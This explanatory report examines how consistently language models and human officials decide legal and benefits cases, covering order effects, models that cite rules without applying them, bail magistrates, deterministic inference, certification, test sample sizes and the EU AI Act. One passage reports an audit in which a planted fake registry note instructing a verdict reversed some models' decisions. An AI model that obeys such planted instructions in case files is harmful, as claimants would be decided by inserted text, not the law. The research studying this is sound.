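Suttle and Lillis had four language models act as advocates and write 1,200 arguments about the 15 split decisions. Each of the 20 judge set-ups then received the facts of a case and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so the better advocate in each pairing would win half the time if skill made no difference. The better advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. Large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the harder judges to sway, with the better advocate winning about 60% to 63% of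 the time.

Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a point the judge would have missed. An advocate given the arguments from the real case beat a copy without them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The researchers found no similar justification for the effect of the order of the arguments. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

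Part of that change would have happened anyway, because a model's answers can vary from run to run even when nothing else has changed. If a model gives its usual answer a share *p* of the time, two runs will disagree between 1 − *p* and 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time. The low end applies when all the variation comes from cases on which the model is evenly split, and the high end when the variation is spread evenly across cases. The table compares this range with the reversals the researchers observed. The comparison is rough because they measured *p* without giving the models any arguments.

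| Judge | Usual answer on repeats (*p*) | Disagreement expected from repetition alone | Verdicts changed by reversing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 93% | 7–13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 92% | 8–15% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88% | 12–21% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 28–40% | 58% |

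Order clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model when nothing changed, but may have made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The form of the conversation also affected Claude. It switched sides in 11% of trials when it saw only the facts and an argument against its earlier verdict, and in 55% when the same kind of argument came as a reply to that verdict. A model can therefore be very consistent when a case is repeated unchanged and still treat that case differently for reasons unrelated to its merits.

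### Stopped clocks

Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models a plain yes-or-no question about each of 138 insurance disputes, and three models gave the same answer every time. Two small Llama models always said the policyholder was covered, and a larger one always said the policyholder was not. Three other models each gave the same answer at least 127 times. The researchers compare such models to a stopped clock, which is sometimes right by chance.

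A model that gives every case the same answer does very well on most tests of consistency. Its answer doesn't change when the tester repeats a question or changes the policyholder's race or sex. It can also seem fairly accurate. In 84 of the 138 disputes, most of the people who considered the case thought the policyholder was covered, so a model that always said yes would agree with the majority 61% of the time. But it would never reject a bad claim, and a model that always said no would never accept a good one.

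The answers of one of the small Llama models depended heavily on how the question was worded and hardly at all on what had happened to the policyholder. It ignored the facts under the plain wording, and in 129 of the 138 disputes its answers to the nine wordings split five to four.

Other scores can have the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were among the models that contradicted themselves least on the factual questions that Faghih and colleagues reworded, but in another part of the study both declined to answer more than 95% of such questions. In the legal persuasion tests, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning appeared to be the hardest judge to persuade, yet it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the arguments swapped places. Good advocates seem to have had little effect on it mainly because it couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

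A program that rejects every applicant, Fleisher's example, satisfies Dwork's formula for individual fairness. A consistency score that covers only irrelevant changes has the same flaw, because a model that always gives the same answer would score at least as well as a competent judge. The judge seldom changes a decision when an irrelevant fact changes, but usually does when a decisive one changes. To tell the two apart, testers also need pairs of cases that *should* get different answers. A model that decided by coin toss would change its answer about half the time on both kinds of pair.

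### Does the cited rule decide the case?

A language model may name the right law but reach its verdict in some other way, so naming the law doesn't show that the model applied it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the legal question. For example, a model might be asked whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters without consent violated the right to private life, and then whether they violated the ban on torture. A model that applies the law it names should usually answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

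The audit covered seven models with publicly available weights, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. When told to name the governing law, they named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers. On European human rights cases, the six smaller models changed their verdict between 31% and 59% of the time when the right in question changed from private life to freedom from torture. Keeping the same verdict is not necessarily a mistake, since the state may have violated neither right, or both.

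Pairs of cases with different correct answers give better evidence, because a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one. In a test on confidentiality agreements, the correct answers differed in 12 of the 30 pairs. Six models each changed their verdict in only six to eight of those 12, so they got at least one answer wrong in a third to a half of them, whether or not they named the correct clause. Twelve pairs leave a wide margin of error, and the audit did not include the leading commercial models. Size didn't reliably help, since the 70B model changed its verdict more often than any other on US Supreme Court cases but not on human rights cases.

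In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent in an American judgment with "Doe v. Roe". The models then chose a different legal conclusion in at most 22% of cases. This is weaker evidence against the models, because the rest of the text may have contained enough information to choose correctly, and a good lawyer might also have ignored the name.

The models more readily followed text that had no legal force. The researchers added a fake registry note to the human rights cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models did so in 73% to 96% of cases. They would have found a violation in many of those cases without the note, but it reversed their original verdict in 19% to 41%. An agency that lets applicants upload documents could be deciding some cases by instructions that applicants have inserted in their files.

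If an agency tells a claimant that she lost under a certain regulation, she is entitled to assume that the regulation made the difference. If the agency's language model would also have refused her under an unrelated regulation, the citation doesn't explain the decision. It also gives her a poor basis for an appeal, because she may end up disputing a rule that had no effect.

### Are human judges more consistent?

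Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. The 21 magistrates decided whether to release people on a promise to return to court or require money first. The researchers matched cases that looked similar in the court's records. The same magistrate decided two similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

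Most of the magistrates seemed to follow their own rules. For 17 of the 21, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants could predict at least 85% of their decisions, after the researchers excluded those that no simple model could explain. But the rules differed between magistrates, so the court as a whole treated people inconsistently even if each magistrate was consistent. For example, models of two magistrates predicted different decisions for 94% of the defendants aged 24 or under.

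Asylum decisions can vary even more. In *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of the American system, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

The Texas court's records omit things that magistrates knew, such as how violent an assault was, so some of the matched cases were not alike. The percentages therefore make the magistrates look less consistent than they were. Excluding the decisions that no simple model could explain, about 18% of the total, probably makes them look more consistent than they were.

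Chance agreement also complicates the comparison. Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of the cases. Two magistrates who each refused it at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. A magistrate who refused everyone would be perfectly self-consistent, like the Llama model that rejected every insurance claim.

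We also can't compare the magistrates' 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 97%, because the model saw exactly the same text each time, while the magistrates saw different people whose records looked similar. The model also had harder cases. Appeals with a dissent are a biased sample, since researchers chose them because the judges disagreed. On a panel that splits two to one, only one of the three possible pairs of judges agrees. So although the three models in the study of 500 appeals agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, that doesn't show they are more consistent than judges in general.

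If a court proposes to replace 21 magistrates with one language model, it should compare the model with the whole group, since a defendant can't choose who hears the case. Even a model that sometimes contradicts itself could reduce the total variation in decisions. The court should test the model on ordinary bail files, written by different people and with irrelevant details changed, and count how often it responds to facts that ought to matter. It should also compare the model with a published points system, which would always give the same result for the same facts and be much easier to check.

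An operator can't defend a harm its system has already done just by showing that the system is more consistent than people. Suppose a language model refuses a woman's claim for benefits but would have approved it if run again on the same file. The agency might truthfully say that its old staff disagreed with one another even more often. That could be a good reason to buy the system, but it doesn't support the claim that the agency applied the same rule to her as to everyone else.

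## Can a learned model be made, and shown, to follow a consistent rule?

An agency can stop a language model from giving the same claimant two different answers. It is harder to make the model treat similar claimants alike, and to prove that it does. Engineers have several remedies for different kinds of inconsistency.

### Fixing the order of the sums

One remedy removes the rounding differences that can change a language model's answers. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. Its engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on how many requests the computer processed at once, and all 1,000 answers matched. This approach, called *deterministic inference*, increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42 in a test on a smaller model.

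Deterministic inference ensures only that the same input always produces the same output. A model might still treat "Flat 2" differently from "Apartment 3" every time. Cases so finely balanced that rounding decided them are still decided by rounding, but now the same way on every run. The method is still useful because an auditor or a court can rerun a disputed decision and get the result the claimant got.

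### Taking a vote

An operator could also ask a language model the same question many times and use the most common answer. If the model gives its usual answer 70% of the time, a majority of 25 runs will match that answer about 98% of the time. This makes decisions more repeatable, but it takes 25 times as much computation and doesn't help when the model's answers are evenly split.

Voting among separately trained models has the same weakness, which is why Cooper and colleagues withheld an answer when too many models disagreed. They also tried averaging the models within groups and then taking a vote among the groups, so that fewer votes would be too close to give an answer. On the Old Adult income data, this version gave more answers than the simple vote, but it was wrong for 14% of the people it gave an answer for, compared with 8% for the simple vote and 17% for a single model. The simple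 vote also withheld answers about men more often than about women, so an operator using it would send men to a human official more often.

A vote among models makes a person's result depend less on accidents of training, so retraining should change fewer results. It doesn't ensure that similar people are treated alike or that the announced rule is followed, because all the models may make the same unjustified distinction or depart from the rule. Small models take little computing to train, and Cooper and colleagues trained several million in about ten hours of computer time. But few operators could afford to train a hundred large language models, and any operator that withholds answers in some cases has to pay people to decide them.

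### Training for the same answer

Developers can instead train one model to respond in the same way to equivalent questions. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) tested this with a very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The training used real questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. The model wrote several answers to both versions, and the training method made answers like those that scored above the group's average more likely.

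The score depended on *entropy*, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are, which the researchers used as a rough guide to how much information an answer contained. An answer scored well if its entropy was high and close to the entropy of the answer to the other version. Training brought the averages closer together:

| Questions | Entropy before (male / female) | Entropy after (male / female) |
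|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56 / 4.62 | 4.56 / 4.56 |
| Investments | 4.35 / 4.56 | 4.45 / 4.48 |

Neither of the original gaps was statistically significant, so there may have been no real difference to remove. When the researchers tested 51 questions one at a time, three had a significant gap before training and two had one afterwards, but chance alone would produce two or three.

A more basic problem is that entropy doesn't measure an answer's meaning. "Approve Ana, refuse Ben" and "Approve Ben, refuse Ana" contain the same letters, so their entropy is identical. A developer who wanted similar cases treated alike would have to reward matching verdicts on those cases. Those verdicts would also have to be rewarded for being correct, because a model that refuses everybody is also consistent.

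Prabhune and colleagues cite other training methods that did make models more consistent across rewordings. Such training can make a model better at treating like cases alike, but it can't guarantee this when the cases differ in ways the training didn't cover. Someone also has to decide which questions are equivalent. A model trained to ignore sex when recommending jobs could give dangerous medical advice if it also ignored sex when answering questions about pregnancy.

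### Guarantees for similar cases

*Formal certification* proves mathematically that no difference within a stated range can change the outcome. A simple rule can be certified by hand. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of annual income and two points for each year in the applicant's current job, and approves everyone with at least 100 points. An applicant with $90,000 and ten years has 110. Someone with up to $5,000 less income and up to two fewer years in the job has at most 5 + 4 = 9 fewer points. That leaves at least 101, so the lender must approve that person too.

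A neural network, the kind of learned model behind most modern AI, combines its inputs in far more complicated ways. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking such guarantees for a common type of network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their program could check aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each. Large language models are far larger, with billions of adjustable numbers.

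In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found a way to certify larger networks. They add random noise to many copies of an input and use the network's most common answer. The more often that answer appears, the larger the change to the input that provably can't alter the result. On a standard set of photographs, their system gave a correct answer with a guarantee for 49% of them, but the guarantee covered only changes that a person would hardly notice. The system could need to run the network 100,000 times for one photograph, and the guarantee had a small chance of being wrong because it relied on random samples.

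Certification comes closest to ensuring that similar people are treated similarly, as Dwork and colleagues define it, but someone must still choose how to measure the similarity between two people. It also can't protect people close to the cutoff between a yes and a no, who are often the most likely to complain.

Language adds another difficulty, because inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a claim, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. A certificate that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the text could therefore require the same answer to opposite claims, yet not cover two wordings of the same claim.

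### Training a model to apply written rules

Some AI companies write a document describing how a model should behave and train the model to follow it. OpenAI calls its document a Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In principle, this could ensure that the model follows its rules, because outsiders can compare its behaviour with the published text.

The text of a specification leaves room for disagreement. In October 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile aims, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Three models also judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, and they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.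 The researchers were looking for hard cases, so these results don't measure how often models disagree about ordinary requests, but they are still relevant because people bring complaints about hard cases too.

Sadhu and colleagues found that a model can also name a rule without applying it. An operator therefore has to test whether changing the rule changes the outcome when it should.

If a rule is precise enough for a computer to check every decision against it, the operator could usually program the rule directly instead of using a learned model. A benefits agency could use a language model only to find facts in a claimant's documents, such as when her job ended, and let an ordinary program calculate what she is owed. Once it had the facts, the program would ensure rule conformity and stable trade-offs. The model could still misread a payslip, but the claimant could see which fact was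 wrong and correct it. This arrangement doesn't work for a rule that requires judgement, such as "give the shelter place to whoever needs it most".

### How many tests are enough?

Most operators will have to rely on tests instead of proofs. Suppose a tester writes pairs of cases that should get the same outcome and counts how often the outcomes differ. If the true rate of such reversals is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is

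*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Pairs tested, with no reversals | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system with a perfect score on ten pairs could therefore still reverse itself in a quarter of cases. A perfect score on three hundred pairs is much better evidence, but it still allows a reversal rate of 1%. At that rate, an agency that decides 200,000 claims a year would give 2,000 people a result that an irrelevant detail would have changed.

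The pairs have to be independent. If a tester takes 30 claims and rewords each one ten times, she may learn little more from the 300 pairs than she would from 30, because a model that handles one version of an easy claim correctly will probably handle the others too. A good overall result can also include little evidence about a particular group. If only ten of the 300 pairs involve callers with an unfamiliar accent, the reversal rate for those callers could still be 26%.

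The test cases must also resemble the real ones. Suppose that 90% of an agency's claims are clear and never produce a reversal, while the other 10% are borderline and produce one 20% of the time. The overall reversal rate is 2%. A tester who uses only clear examples will never find a reversal, however many she tries. If she draws 300 claims at random from the agency's files and writes an equivalent version of each, she has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one.

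Random sampling does not protect against people who look for weaknesses. A lawyer who tries twenty wordings of every claim may find reversals far more often than the tester did. Certification protects better because it applies to every input within its range, but it is rarely available for language.

These results apply only to the tested version of the system. Retraining can produce an equally accurate model that gives many people different results, so an operator that updates its model needs to repeat the test, preferably with new pairs. If developers have used the old pairs to correct the model, its success on them shows only that the corrections worked for those pairs.

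An operator also has to show that the model it tested is the one it used. Kroll and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for doing this without publishing the model. The operator commits to a particular program in advance and can later prove that the same program produced each decision.

### Keeping some cases for people

Matched-pair tests can miss a mistake that the system makes about everyone. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), Engstrom and Ho propose a method that could find it, which they call *prospective benchmarking*. When an American agency adopts an AI tool, it would set aside a random share of cases for officials to decide in the usual way, without the tool. Because the split is random, any systematic difference in the results should come from the tool and not from the kind of case.

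Comparisons without random selection are much weaker evidence. The US Social Security Administration had software that grouped similar disability cases, and it compared branches that had volunteered to use the software with branches that had refused. The volunteering branches might have done better simply because their managers were more committed to improvement.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a year and gives 500 to officials. It also runs the software on those 500 without showing anyone the answers. The officials and the software disagree about 60 claims, and a panel of experts finds that the software was wrong about 40 of them. Those 40 are 8% of the sample, so the software would make roughly 800 such mistakes if it decided all 10,000 claims. The number could be higher, because the panel never examined claims that the officials and the software both got wrong.

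Robodebt's averaging was repeatable, but it would probably have failed such a check within weeks, because officials who contacted employers would have found that many people owed nothing.

Engstrom and Ho add that regular benchmarking would reveal when a model has become outdated because claimants or their circumstances have changed. It would also give an agency a standard for judging software whose workings a contractor keeps secret, and help officials keep the skills to decide cases themselves.

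The officials are an imperfect standard. People who have worked with the software for years may look only for the problems it usually flags, and so miss what it misses. Those who fear for their jobs may take unusual care with the benchmark cases, while those who like the software may copy what they expect it to do. Engstrom and Ho suggest using staff who had substantial experience before the software arrived, and having them work in teams.

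Sending randomly chosen claims to officials can also make decisions less consistent. If officials approve more claims than the software does, two identical claimants may get different results because only one was sent to an official. The agency could reduce this unfairness by reviewing every disagreement between an official and the software before it tells the claimant the result.

Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will do all this voluntarily, because they have little incentive to discover that a new system has failed. Congress or the president could require benchmarking. Courts could also treat a decision made with an unbenchmarked AI system as arbitrary, although many claimants would first have to overcome limits on what courts may review.

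### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has come closest to making consistency a legal requirement for AI. Its AI Act sets special requirements for *high-risk* systems, including many used for hiring, assessing credit and dispatching ambulances. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

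These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

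The Act also doesn't define "consistently". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, suggest that it could mean that a measure such as accuracy varies little over time. A model that was 90% accurate in January and 90% accurate in July would pass, even if an update in between had changed which people it got wrong. On this reading, Article 15 requires steady performance but not consistency in any of the four senses. Steady performance is useful, but it doesn't show that a claimant was treated like anyone else.

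Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The German standards body DIN lists the standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

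### Does the Act cover predictive multiplicity?

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) find a stronger requirement by reading Article 15 together with the Act's documentation rules. Those rules require developers to describe a system's accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. They argue that if equally accurate models disagree about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person, and that developers should give operators a way to check for such disagreement.

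One proposed measure is the *conflict ratio*, the share of models that disagree with the majority. For the ten dispatch models that split seven to three over the ambulance, the ratio is 0.3. Calculating it need not take a huge number of models. In a test on the COMPAS data, 500 models revealed disagreement about 48% of people, while an exhaustive search that produced more than two million models revealed it for 52%. It was important to vary the training data as well as the models' settings, because comparing models trained on identical data tended to miss the conflict.

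The legal argument is weaker than the technical one. Frohnapfel and colleagues rely on a shortened version of the Act's phrase. Nolte and colleagues quote it as "specific persons or groups of persons" and connect it with research on different error rates for different groups. A developer could therefore argue that reporting accuracy separately for men and women, or for younger and older people, is enough to comply. Frohnapfel and colleagues could reply that "persons" must add something to "groups of persons". But the duty to give operators this information applies only "when appropriate", and Nolte and colleagues regard some variation from random starts and data samples as unavoidable.

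A developer could also object that agreement between models doesn't show that they are accurate, and that the models being compared may not be equally good. In one experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's accuracy of about 78%. Someone refused by the best model has a weaker complaint if the models that would have accepted her are right only 68% of the time.

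Frohnapfel and colleagues concede that the Act doesn't say which individuals a developer should examine, and that a developer often can't know whom its customers will assess. They therefore propose giving the operator a tool to check each person, and having the operator involve a human when the models conflict strongly. They present this as good practice beyond the operator's current duties. So even if a court accepted their reading of the Act, knowing that its models were evenly split about a claimant would not by itself bar an operator from letting one of them decide.
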